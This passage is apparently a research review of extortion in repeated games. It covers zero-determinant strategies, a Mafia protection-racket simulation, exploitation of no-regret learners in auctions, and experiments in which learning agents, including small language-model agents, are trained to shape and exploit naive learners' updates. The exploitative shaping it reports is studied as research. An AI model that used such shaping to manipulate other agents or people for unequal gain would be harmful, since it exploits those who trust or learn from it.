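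Commenters suggested that people who refuse blackmail could set up a joint defence fund and make their membership public. One objected that ten members among a thousand others would still be vulnerable. Another replied that the group's size would not matter if members could reliably identify themselves, since the blackmailer could then leave them alone. But the blackmailer must also be able to show everyone else that she can tell members from non-members, because otherwise sparing the members might encourage others to refuse.

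Two further suggestions rely on coordination. Victims could pay one of their number to resist, choosing whoever would lose least by doing so, or defendants could all reject plea bargains and overload the courts. The commenter who described the second plan estimated that 90% or more of cases end in plea bargains, but pointed out that the defendants face something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Protection rackets

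Shopkeepers face a similar dilemma in models of Mafia rackets. Each shopkeeper does better to pay than to be punished, but all of them would gain if nobody paid (Elsenbroich 2014, *Simulating Extortees*). In the short paper on the same model, Elsenbroich explains that the extorters might then give up, because continuing to punish everyone would not be profitable.

*The Addio Pizzo movement* (Elsenbroich, 2016) describes a later version with 1,000 shopkeepers and ten extorters spread over a grid. Each extorter can punish one shopkeeper a day if it has enough money to cover the cost. The shopkeepers earn 400 a month, the extorters demand 100 of this, and a punishment does 1,000,000 of damage. Each month, a shopkeeper refuses to pay if the damage multiplied by the perceived probability of punishment is less than 100, which requires a probability below 1 in 10,000. The perceived probability jumps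 to 1 when the shopkeeper sees a punishment nearby, and is divided by 1.1 on each later day without one.

In the model, one punishment keeps every shopkeeper who sees it paying for about three months, and payment becomes and remains widespread with very few punishments. This fits Armstrong's argument that an extortioner can control many victims by punishing one.

Elsenbroich then changed how shopkeepers decide. With normative reasoning, they divide the perceived probability by the number of people they see refusing. With collective reasoning, they compare the expected damage with their group's total payments instead of their own payment. The table shows how long a shopkeeper who has seen a punishment takes to become willing to refuse under each rule.

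| How the shopkeeper decides | Days without another punishment |
|---|---|
| Considers only his own payment | 97 |
| Also sees ten others refusing | 73 |
| Considers the payments of a group of 180 | 43 |
| Does both | 18 |

In the simulations, neither change had much effect alone, although collective reasoning slightly increased resistance when both the groups and the extorters' territories were very large. Together, the two changes could end the extortion once groups reached about 180 members, particularly where each extorter covered a large territory. As more shopkeepers refused to pay, others became more willing to refuse, until the extorters could not punish enough of them or ran out of money.

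Law enforcement also mattered mainly when shopkeepers reasoned in both ways. In that case, stopping three of the ten extorters from punishing greatly reduced payments. Under the other decision rules, extorters who could not punish usually kept collecting money because shopkeepers had seen what the other extorters could do. Making each punishment more expensive also had little effect as long as extorters rarely needed to punish.

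Elsenbroich describes the model as abstract and its numbers as largely arbitrary. The model's version of collective reasoning also assumes much of the result. The shopkeeper adds up the payments of everyone in the group but counts the expected damage to only one of them. If he counted the damage to everyone, the group's size would cancel out and he would decide as he does when reasoning alone. Ignoring the damage to the others makes sense only if the extorters can punish very few members of a group that refuses together.

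That limit on punishment is the main weakness of targeted extortion in this model. Ten extorters can punish at most ten people a day, which is enough when refusals are rare but not when hundreds of shopkeepers refuse at once. By contrast, a ZD extortioner playing separate games can respond to every victim in every round.

The Sicilian movement Addiopizzo, which inspired the model, is much like the defence fund that the commenters proposed. Businesses pledge not to pay protection money, a committee examines their finances, and members display a sticker. Seven students started the movement in 2004. By 2016 it had about 1,000 member businesses, but around 80% of businesses were still paying.

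### Exploiting one no-regret learner

An extortioner can also exploit the way a victim learns. No-regret learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so the results below concern other games. Deng and colleagues showed that a strategic player can get nearly her Stackelberg value, which is the payoff she would get by publicly committing to a strategy, and asked when she can get more.

She cannot do so if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. But if the learner has three or more actions, she sometimes can against a mean-based learner, which almost always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Many standard algorithms are mean-based. In Deng and colleagues' example, each cell gives the strategic player's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

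| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Her Stackelberg value is 0. She wants the learner to play Right while she plays Bottom, but if she commits to Bottom, the learner's best reply is Middle. Instead, she plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner soon settles on Left. Then she switches to Bottom. Left quickly loses its small lead, but Middle takes the entire second half to recover from the large deficit it built up in the first. The learner therefore plays Right almost until the end, and she averages about 1 per round.

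A learner with no swap regret avoids this trap. For each action it has used, it compares its payoff with what a different action would have earned in those same rounds. In the example, this comparison would show that Middle would have earned 1 more in each of the rounds when it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that a strategic player cannot get more than her Stackelberg value per round against such a learner in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that for any learner without this property, there is some game in which a strategic player can beat that value by a fixed amount per round.

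The same weakness appears in contracts. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), an employer pays generously at first and then nothing, and a mean-based worker keeps working for a while because of the earlier rewards. Against a worker with low swap regret, the employer could do no better than with the best fixed contract.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this protection can take a long time to become effective, and that it requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several stages. Exploitation can also be computationally hard to plan well. However, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, choosing the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round does almost as well as the best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*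 (2025) also points to auctions in which researchers have found strategies that become close to optimal as the game gets longer.

### Selling to several learners

In auctions, a seller can exploit any number of learners at once. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) showed that a seller can take almost the full value of an item from one mean-based buyer, and identified the case of several buyers as the next problem. With one buyer, the seller can give the item away in many rounds and recover the money later. With several, she must also make sure that the item usually goes to whoever values it most, or she loses some of the value she hopes to collect.

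*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem for any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. After a short set-up period, the auction runs in long phases. In the first half of each phase, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Winning buyers make a profit, so each buyer learns to prefer the bid the seller intends for a buyer with their value. In the second half, the highest bidder still wins but also pays a surcharge.

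For example, a buyer who values the item at 0.8 might pay 0.5 each time he wins in the first half of a phase and 1.1 in the second. He loses money in the second half but keeps making the same bid because its earlier profits still make it look best. By the end of the phase, he has paid an average of about 0.8 per item. In the next phase he is drawn to a new bid, and the process repeats.

The seller can bring her average revenue as close as she likes to the expected value of the item to the buyer who values it most. No seller could earn more from no-regret buyers, because a buyer can always bid zero and lose nothing. The buyers therefore gain almost nothing by taking part, much as a victim's gains approach zero when a two-player extortioner raises χ without limit.

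Cai and colleagues describe the auction as impractical, partly because it relies on buyers bidding more than the item is worth to them. If buyers never overbid, the best auction for a single buyer is fairly simple. The buyer pays his own bid if he wins, and the minimum bid falls over time. The natural extension of this auction to several buyers is not always optimal, and the best auction for several buyers is unknown. This makes the seller's problem harder, but it does not show that buyers are safer when there are more of them.

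D'Andrea's finding that a strategic player can lose her Stackelberg guarantee against two learners may seem to conflict with the auction result. In another of D'Andrea's examples, the learners cycle through three outcomes that earn the strategic player 0, 0 and −1, an average of −1/3, although every Nash equilibrium between the learners would give her 0. She can still guarantee herself the value of the worst correlated equilibrium the learners might reach, provided they meet a condition closely related to no swap regret. In a correlated equilibrium, the learners' moves may depend on each other, but neither learner could gain by consistently replacing one of its actions with another.

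The auctioneer sets the rules, whereas D'Andrea's strategic player has only one action in these examples and cannot change what the learners earn from coordinating with each other. The auctioneer decides who wins and what each buyer pays under every combination of bids, and she can change these rules from round to round. In the first half of each phase, she makes the intended bid the best one whatever the other buyers do, so their coordination does not matter. In the second half, she can raise one winner's price without charging anyone else.

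In a public goods game, the rules fix the value of a player's contribution and divide it equally among the group, so she can't change what it is worth or direct it to particular members. A zero-determinant (ZD) extortioner who plays a separate game against each opponent can reward or punish them individually, but she can't change the payoffs of those games.

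## Experiments with learning algorithms in pairs

In the theory, an extortioner follows a strategy worked out in advance, but in experiments with learning algorithms, an agent learns to extort through training. Researchers train it to maximise its payoff over many of its opponent's updates, instead of over a single game. All the experiments below use two-player games, most often the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

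### LOLA and M-FOS

This line of work began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent developed by Foerster and colleagues that calculates a naive opponent's next learning step. Two LOLA agents can learn to play tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires its opponent's payoffs and learning rule, plans only a few learning steps ahead, and treats every opponent as a naive learner, even another LOLA agent.

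*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed these limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next episode of play, and the score is the total payoff over 100 episodes. The opponent updates its policy after each episode. M-FOS needs no formula for these updates, although in the prisoner's dilemma it sees the opponent's current policy.

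In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, which averaged −1.52.

M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. Because the learner changes its policy in small steps, it keeps cooperating for a while after cooperation has stopped benefiting it. To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that sees M-FOS's next policy and calculates the best reply to it. M-FOS could no longer profit from slow learning and settled on something close to ZD extortion,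 which gave it a payoff of −0.71.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA under one of two training methods, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Under the other method, the two agents scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation. Two M-FOS agents trained together also cooperated, averaging −1.01, but only with a training schedule that started them against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

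### Extortion from a longer horizon

To explain why such a schedule works, Meulemans and colleagues first reduced the problem to a game in which they could calculate every expected payoff exactly. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent's policy consists of five probabilities, four for a memory-one strategy and one for the opening move.

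The learning-aware agent adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise the sum

V₁(θ₁, θ₂⁽⁰⁾) + V₁(θ₁, θ₂⁽¹⁾) + … + V₁(θ₁, θ₂⁽ᴹ⁾).

Here V₁ is the agent's expected payoff in one game, θ₂⁽⁰⁾ is a naive learner's random starting policy, and each later θ₂ is the learner's policy after one more step towards a higher payoff for itself. A naive agent would maximise only one term of the sum. The full sum does not refer to extortion, but agents that maximised it got naive learners to cooperate on unequal terms, even when the agents themselves started by always defecting.

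The agents' first step away from defection is small. When an agent always defects, the training signal is zero for all its probabilities except that of cooperating after a round in which only the opponent cooperated. Suppose the agent raises this probability to p and otherwise keeps defecting. A learner that cooperates once loses 1 point, then gains 2 in the next round with probability p, for an expected change of 2p − 1. If p is above 1/2, cooperating raises the learner's expected score. A smaller p still reduces the expected loss from cooperating, so a learner that starts out cooperating some of the time stops more slowly. The agent gains 2 points each time the learner cooperates alone and loses only p on average by cooperating in return.

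Meulemans and colleagues tested whether the learned policies were extortionate in the technical sense by finding the ZD strategy closest to each policy from 64 training runs. ZD strategies fitted these policies well but fitted 64 random policies poorly. An exact match was unlikely because the training game gives slightly less weight to later rounds and because the agent earns payoffs throughout the opponent's learning, not just at the end.

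### Why two extortioners learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues next trained two agents against each other, both of which had learned to extort naive learners. Both moved from extortion to cooperation. In this simple game, neither agent was still shaping the other, because each had a single policy that stayed the same from game to game, so its training signal against the other agent was the same as a naive learner's. Each therefore learned to cooperate more, which is the best reply to an extortioner.

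The two-player theory predicts this escape from deadlock for extortioners who are still learning, but the agents must first have learned to extort. When learning-aware agents trained only against each other, they stayed in mutual defection because they never encountered an opponent that responded to a change in their behaviour. When they trained in a mixed pool with naive learners, they reached cooperation. Playing against naive learners rewarded a move from defection to extortion, and playing against other learning-aware agents rewarded a move from extortion to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues ran these comparisons with 32 random seeds, each of which fixed the random choices in one training run.

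Two further tests started the mixed pool from particular strategies. Agents that began close to constant defection soon learned to shape naive learners, but took longer to learn to cooperate with each other. Shaping a naive learner gives an agent little reason to open with cooperation, and the probability of doing so rose only under pressure from the other learning-aware agent. Agents that began with tit-for-tat drifted towards policies that bring naive learners to cooperate faster, while still cooperating fully with each other.

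The same two pressures explain when LOLA succeeds. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. If it simulates one or two learning steps, the simulated learner's policy stays close to that of the real opponent, which is itself trying to extort. Both pressures therefore act on LOLA, and pairs of LOLA agents cooperate. If it simulates 20 steps, the simulated learner's policy ends up far from the real opponent's, and only the pressure to extort remains.

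Across 64 seeds, pairs of LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead got low payoffs because each agent tried to extort the other and neither gave in. When Meulemans and colleagues fixed one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner, which showed that the agents had not simply learned to defect. Adding some naive learning to the agents' updates improved the result. At 20 steps, the best mixture gave LOLA's own signal a weight of 0.4, compared with 1 at one or two steps.

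### From exact payoffs to neural networks

Real agents have to estimate payoffs from play, and a naive learner usually updates on a batch of games. If the batch contains 16 games, one action by the shaper changes the learner's update by only about a sixteenth as much as it would in a single game, but the updated policy then affects all 16 games that follow. M-FOS gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to these later effects, so the benefit of shaping has too little influence on training. COALA-PG, the training method of Meulemans and colleagues, corrects this weighting and, unlike LOLA, does not require access to the opponent's parameters.

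One study used COALA-PG to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step, on series of 20 games of 10 rounds each. A network trained only against naive learners defected little at first and exploited them towards the end of the series. In a mixed pool, where three-quarters of opponents were naive, the trained networks extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, although they had to tell the two apart from play alone. The same networks all ended up defecting when trained with the M-FOS rule instead. However, when an M-FOS agent trained against a COALA-PG agent, both cooperated, averaging about 0.85 per round out of a possible 1.

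CleanUp-lite, a two-player grid game, tests whether this works when cooperation takes more than one move. Players earn a point for each apple they pick from an orchard, but apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in a nearby river, and stop growing when the river holds three patches of dirt. The river starts with three, so someone has to clean it before there are any apples to pick. Each player would rather harvest while the other cleans. A player can also zap the other, which usually freezes them for five steps.

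Agents trained with COALA-PG got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other after training in a mixed pool, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with other methods. Each of these neural-network results comes from five seeds.

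Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tried to replicate the work in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. No code was available, so they rebuilt COALA-PG from its description. Their version learned to exploit naive learners, even faster than the original, but did not reproduce the cooperation in the mixed pool. The exact calculations do not depend on this result, but it weakens the evidence that neural networks reach cooperation in the same way.

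### Agents that adapt within one game

The mixed pools so far contained naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update rarely. Weis and colleagues found that one kind of agent is enough if it can adapt during a game. Each of their sequence models played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with five random probabilities. The payoffs were again 2, 1, 0 and −1.

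The experiments used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the other, predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts towards the action with the better predicted payoff. The network then retrains on the resulting games. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other across ten seeds.

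Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

- An agent trained only against random memory-one players learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of this first agent learned to extort it. Within the game, the frozen agent behaved like a naive learner and cooperated more because that raised its payoff.
- Two agents that had both learned to extort in this way then trained against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and training reinforced the change.

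The third step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they fell back into mutual defection. The A2C extortioner had also earned more from its frozen victim, about 1.25 a round compared with 0.9 for predictive policy improvement. It played irregularly, which suggests that it had found weaknesses specific to that victim and not just a general way to extort.

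Two changes to the training stopped cooperation from developing. When the agents trained only against each other, they did not need to learn to adapt to different opponents, and they ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the random players stayed in the pool but each agent was told at the start whom it was facing. It could then learn a separate response to each opponent without adapting during the game, so an extortioner had little to exploit.

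In these experiments, agents learned to cooperate because they were open to extortion. Designers who want agents to cooperate without being exploited may therefore lose the cooperation if they prevent extortion without giving the agents another reason to cooperate.

### Language models and the limit on extortion

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a shaper built from a language model scored more than extortion allows. The experimenters trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on 20-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The models answered with a single letter, C or D. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each.

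In the main experiment, one model became the shaper. It saw a running count of past outcomes, and its parameters changed only after five games, while its opponent updated after every game. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10 across five seeds. With these payoffs, a player's average score is 1 plus three times the opponent's cooperation rate, minus its own, so the opponent must have cooperated in almost every round and the shaper in only about 3%.

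An extortionate ZD strategy cannot produce this result. It keeps both players' gains over mutual defection in a fixed positive ratio, so the gains must be positive or negative together. The gains cannot both be negative, because every outcome gives the pair at least 2 points in total. The victim therefore gets at least 1. If he gets exactly 1, the extortioner can get at most 3.67, which happens when he always cooperates and she cooperates in a third of rounds.

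The same limit applies to any fixed strategy once the opponent has finished learning, because the opponent can always secure 1 point by defecting. The shaper beat the limit because its opponent had not found this better reply. One likely reason is that a model that almost never defects gets little experience of what defecting would earn. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady while its opponent kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The final scores come from games played after training had stopped, so they do not show how long the opponent would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

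The shaper averaged at least 3.95 against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, so the result did not depend on an unusually trusting opponent. The running count did not explain the result either. When a naive learner received a similar count, covering only the current game, both players still ended up defecting, so the shaper needed the longer horizon.

The same training can also steer an opponent towards cooperation if that benefits the shaper. When the experimenters raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged, the shaper averaged 5.88 and the opponent 2.86, close to full cooperation. All of these experiments used one small model choosing between two letters. Larger models that can talk to each other might be harder to shape, or better at shaping.

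### A learning rule found by training

Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), rather than training an agent to shape its opponent, as in the work so far. An agent that uses DUOS starts with a random policy. After each 20-round match, the rule uses the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves to calculate how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating after each outcome. It has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

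During its initial training, DUOS faced copies of itself 40% of the time, naive learners 40% of the time, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected the remaining 20%. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over 50 matches against a naive learner, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

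To win this much cooperation, the DUOS agent has to reward cooperation early and withdraw the reward later. When Lee and colleagues used its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

The table compares the three results in which a shaper pushed a learner below the mutual-defection payoff. The limit is the most that an extortionate ZD strategy could earn with the same payoffs.

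| Experiment | Mutual defection pays | Learner's average | Shaper's average | Limit for an extortioner | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | −2 | −2.14 | −0.51 | −0.50 | 100 updates |
| Language models (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*) | 1 | 0.10 | 3.96 | 3.67 | After training |
| DUOS (Lee and colleagues) | 1 | 0.90 | 3.96 | 4.33 | 50 matches |

Only the language-model shaper earned more than an extortioner could. M-FOS came very close to that limit and DUOS fell well short of it, but their averages include the early period when the learner was not yet cooperating. All three shapers gained from the learner's slowness as well as from its preference for a higher payoff. ZD extortion needs only that preference, so it still works against an opponent that has finished learning.

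DUOS also cooperates with copies of itself. Both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches and in 99.8% by the end. This is limited evidence about self-interested agents, because training against a copy rewarded the rule for the average of the two players' payoffs. Training therefore directly favored outcomes that were good for the pair, and the cooperation may not have come from mutual extortion.

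Agents trained to exploit naive learners can do badly against each other without that kind of further training, as they did in the tournament Lee and colleagues ran between learning methods. M-FOS and a variant of it averaged 1.05 and 1.04 against each other, barely more than the payoff for mutual defection. Both could still change their play from match to match, but only by a fixed rule. Like the LOLA agents that looked too far ahead, they had learned to extort but not how to respond to an extortioner.

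DUOS had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, 2.18, despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. In the Coin Game, a dilemma played on a grid, it did not learn to shape its opponent. Its rule was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the version built for that game could only leave the ordinary updates unchanged, shrink them or reverse them.

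In other games, mutual extortion can also end much worse than mutual defection. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the version used by Lu and colleagues, each driver loses 100 in a crash. LOLA learned to drive straight so that its opponent would swerve. This worked against naive learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma gives her opponent a reason to cooperate and loses little while waiting, but if both drivers in Chicken refuse to swerve, they crash every time.

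### Training agents to resist exploitation

A cooperative starting strategy does not protect an agent that then learns naively. Lu and colleagues tested a method that chose its starting policy by taking future learning into account, and the resulting policy was close to tit-for-tat. The method did fairly well against naive learners and LOLA, but M-FOS still led it away from that policy and scored −0.67, while the method scored −1.86.

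Lee and colleagues trained the DUOS rule against exploiters. They froze the rule, trained an opponent to earn as much as possible against it, added that opponent to the training pool and then resumed training the rule. They did this six times. Each exploiter had an advantage that real opponents often lack, since its policy was chosen with access to DUOS's current policy.

The clearest improvement came in matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. DUOS's exploitability, a measure of how much a specially trained opponent can win from it, fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra training raised DUOS's average tournament payoff by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.19.

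Matching pennies is a simpler test of resistance than a social dilemma. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so an agent can protect itself by becoming unpredictable without giving up any gains from cooperation. In a social dilemma, a victim of extortion can resist only by accepting a lower payoff, as unbending strategies do. An agent trained against exploiters that each maximise their own payoff does not necessarily learn to do this.

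### Pairs within a larger population

Several of these experiments trained populations of agents, but the agents always played in pairs, so none of the experiments tests the free-riding among victims that arises in larger groups.

The terms that agents learn in pairs may also be too harsh for a group. In the game used by Weis and colleagues, a player earns twice the opponent's rate of cooperation minus its own. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25, so its victim averaged at most 0.5, however often either of them cooperated. The extortioner therefore gained at least 2.5 times as much as its victim. When ZD strategies extort each other in a group of three, a learner has a reason to cooperate only if that factor is below 2. Three agents that extorted each other on the terms learned in pairs would have no incentive to leave mutual defection, though agents trained in a group might learn milder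 terms.

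## Experiments with learning algorithms in groups of three or more

Learning agents that can extort one opponent have more trouble extorting several at once. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested this most directly, with groups of three to five players, but it is an early result with only five seeds per setting. Later experiments with groups have mostly tested whether agents that all use the same method will cooperate. New shaping methods, such as DUOS (Lee and colleagues, November 2026), are still tested in pairs.

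### One shaper among several learners

Souly and colleagues used a method called SHAPER. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) describe the original two-player version in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. It is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. It needs memory within an episode to reward or punish its opponent's moves, and memory across episodes to track how the opponent is learning. An evolutionary method trains the network by trying many variants and favouring those that score best over a long series of episodes.

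In the group version, each episode lasts 100 rounds. The naive learners all update after every episode, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, while the shaper's parameters change only after 1,000 episodes. Souly and colleagues used four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 point and adds 2 to the payoff of every other player.
- In the snowdrift game, one cooperator is enough to clear the road for everyone.
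- In the tragedy of the commons, everyone gets 5 points if enough players each pay 3.
- In the stag hunt, hunters pay 3 each and succeed only if about half the group or more takes part. Each hunter then adds 6 points to a total that the whole group shares equally.

Only the prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in the strict sense. In the other three games, a player can gain by cooperating when the group would otherwise fall just short.

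With three players, the shaper exploited the naive learners in all four games. With four or five, it exploited them most in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, but struggled in the commons and the stag hunt, where cooperation is beneficial only if enough players join in. SHAPER usually led to higher total payoffs than LOLA, but as groups grew, both methods lost their advantage over groups made up entirely of naive learners.

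Souly and colleagues also varied the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when they were the majority. The total in this game depends only on how many players cooperate. A shaper that mostly defects can raise it only by getting naive learners to cooperate, and each additional shaper means there are fewer naive learners in the group.

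This much exploitation is not in the shapers' interest either. Suppose four of five players are shapers. If all four defect and the naive learner always cooperates, each shaper gains 2 points over mutual defection. If the four cooperate instead, each gains 5 points over mutual defection, even when the naive learner defects. Training selected whole groups of shapers by their success, so it should have favoured cooperation among them, but it seems not to have produced it.

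In the snowdrift game, adding shapers raised the total because only one player has to clear the road, and the shapers could more easily leave this to a naive learner. In the commons and the stag hunt, two shapers succeeded only in groups of three, where one shaper cooperated and the other defected. They failed to coordinate in larger groups.

### Why shaping might weaken

Adding players changes several things at once, and any of them could make shaping harder:

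- Each player may have less influence on the others' payoffs.
- More learners change their policies at the same time, so each of them faces a less stable environment.
- Training has more possibilities to search, and cooperation may pay only if several players try it together.
- An agent may not be able to tell whose move changed its payoff, and so whom to reward or punish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, reduced influence cannot explain a decline with group size, because a cooperator adds 2 points to every other player's payoff however large the group is. Apart from a constant added to every payoff, the game is a public goods game with c = 3 and r/n fixed at 2/3. This ratio is above 1/2, the threshold at which one player can deter a lone defector, so in principle the shaper's threat does not weaken as the group grows.

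The ratio of the shaper's gain to the others' gains still falls. The table shows gains over mutual defection when the shaper always defects and everyone else always cooperates.

| Players | Shaper's gain | Each other player's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

The gap between the shaper and the learners stays at 3 points, so a lower ratio in a larger group is not evidence that the shaper has less control over them.

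The three-player result also goes beyond what ZD extortion can explain. ZD extortion gives each victim his own reason to comply only if r is greater than n − 1, but the shaper exploited two naive learners even though r and n − 1 were both 2. It may have reacted more sharply than a ZD strategy can, or it may have benefited from the learners' slowness, as shapers do in pairs.

In the stag hunt, each player has less influence on the others' payoffs in a larger group. Once a hunt succeeds, each hunter adds 2 points to every player's payoff in a group of three but only 1.2 in a group of five. In both groups, a hunter gives up 3 points to take part.

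In the commons game, groups of four and five both need three cooperators. Souly and colleagues point out that players who choose at random reach that number 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five. Random play also succeeds half the time in a group of three, which needs two cooperators. Two shapers coordinated in the group of three but failed in the group of five, so the odds of finding cooperation by chance cannot fully explain the difference. The larger group also had three naive learners updating at once instead of one, but it differed in other ways too, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the additional learners.

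The design is least useful for studying how knowing who defected affects extortion. Each player's single move per round affects everyone, so even a shaper that knew who had defected could not punish that player alone.

### A fixed enforcer and two learners

Li and Hao varied how the opponents learned while keeping the game fixed. Their simulations used a three-player public goods game with r = 2, which has the same incentives as the three-player prisoner's dilemma above. One player always used win-stay lose-shift, which by their theorems enforces cooperation in this game. For each possible outcome of the previous round, a learner estimated the value of contributing and of holding back. It usually chose the option with the higher estimate and occasionally chose at random.

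They ran three cases:

- When a second player also used win-stay lose-shift, the one remaining player quickly learned to cooperate, and everyone got the full-cooperation payoff of 1.
- When the two other players learned independently, cooperation collapsed.
- When the two learners formed an alliance and knew the enforcer's strategy in advance, they learned to cooperate fully.

Li and Hao attribute the collapse to both learners changing at once. Also, once both learners defect, neither gains by contributing alone.

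An alliance removes both difficulties, because the learners choose their moves together and aim for a joint payoff, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difficulty caused the collapse. Announcing the enforcer's strategy probably mattered less, because it was fixed in every case. Li and Hao conclude that enforcement still works when opponents are "both self-learning and collusive", but in their simulations the two learners cooperated only because they colluded. The evidence is also thin, because they give only one example of each case.

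### Large populations that play in pairs

Many learners can change their strategies at once and still reach cooperation, at least when they play in pairs. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 naive learners that all updated their strategies at the same time. Each learner played a separate repeated donation game against every other, so there was no common pool to free-ride on.

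Each strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and forgiveness, q, is the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Each additional time a learner cooperates, it loses c, and its opponent cooperates p − q more times on average, each worth b to the learner. Cooperating more therefore increases the learner's payoff only against opponents whose p − q is greater than c/b.

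The population ended in constant defection when all the learners had the same learning rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which was 1/2 in the main simulations (b = 1, c = 1/2).

The outcome depended on the slow learners. At first, all learners gain by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, and against such opponents, a player's response to cooperation barely affects its payoff. So from then on, the slow learners lose their forgiveness but keep most of their remaining reciprocity. Once forgiveness has disappeared throughout the population, the slow learners' reciprocity can give the others a reason to cooperate again.

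Some of these reciprocators are extortioners if we ignore the model's small rate of mistakes, although Wolfe and Plotkin mention extortionate strategies as a reason to study a wider range of strategies than their model includes. In the donation game, a player with q = 0 and p between c/b and 1 keeps her gain at (b − cp)/(bp − c) times her opponent's. With p = 0.75, the factor is 2.5. The population passes through a stage that includes extortion before it reaches cooperation, much as the pairs trained by Meulemans and colleagues did.

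Cooperation was also resilient when learning rates varied. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with uniform rates and 500 with varied ones. Populations with varied rates always recovered full reciprocity, while those with uniform rates never did. Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. With 1,000 learners, the result was almost always the same for a given benefit, cost and spread of learning rates, while with 10, some populations cooperated and others did not under the same conditions.

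With small random errors in the updates, a population approached generous tit-for-tat even when all its learners had the same learning rate, but an isolated pair of learners with such errors still ended in mutual defection. This comparison does not show how a pair with different learning rates would behave.

Simultaneous learning therefore does not by itself prevent cooperation. The shared payoffs of the public goods game probably contributed to the collapse in Li and Hao's simulations, but their learners also used trial and error instead of exact payoffs.

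### Whether learners form alliances

Li and Hao gave their learners an alliance, but independent learners rarely form one on their own. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so two players can gain together only at the expense of a third. If the third player's strategy is fixed, the other two may face a dilemma, because each is tempted to let the other down or fears that the other will do so. They found such a dilemma in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games.

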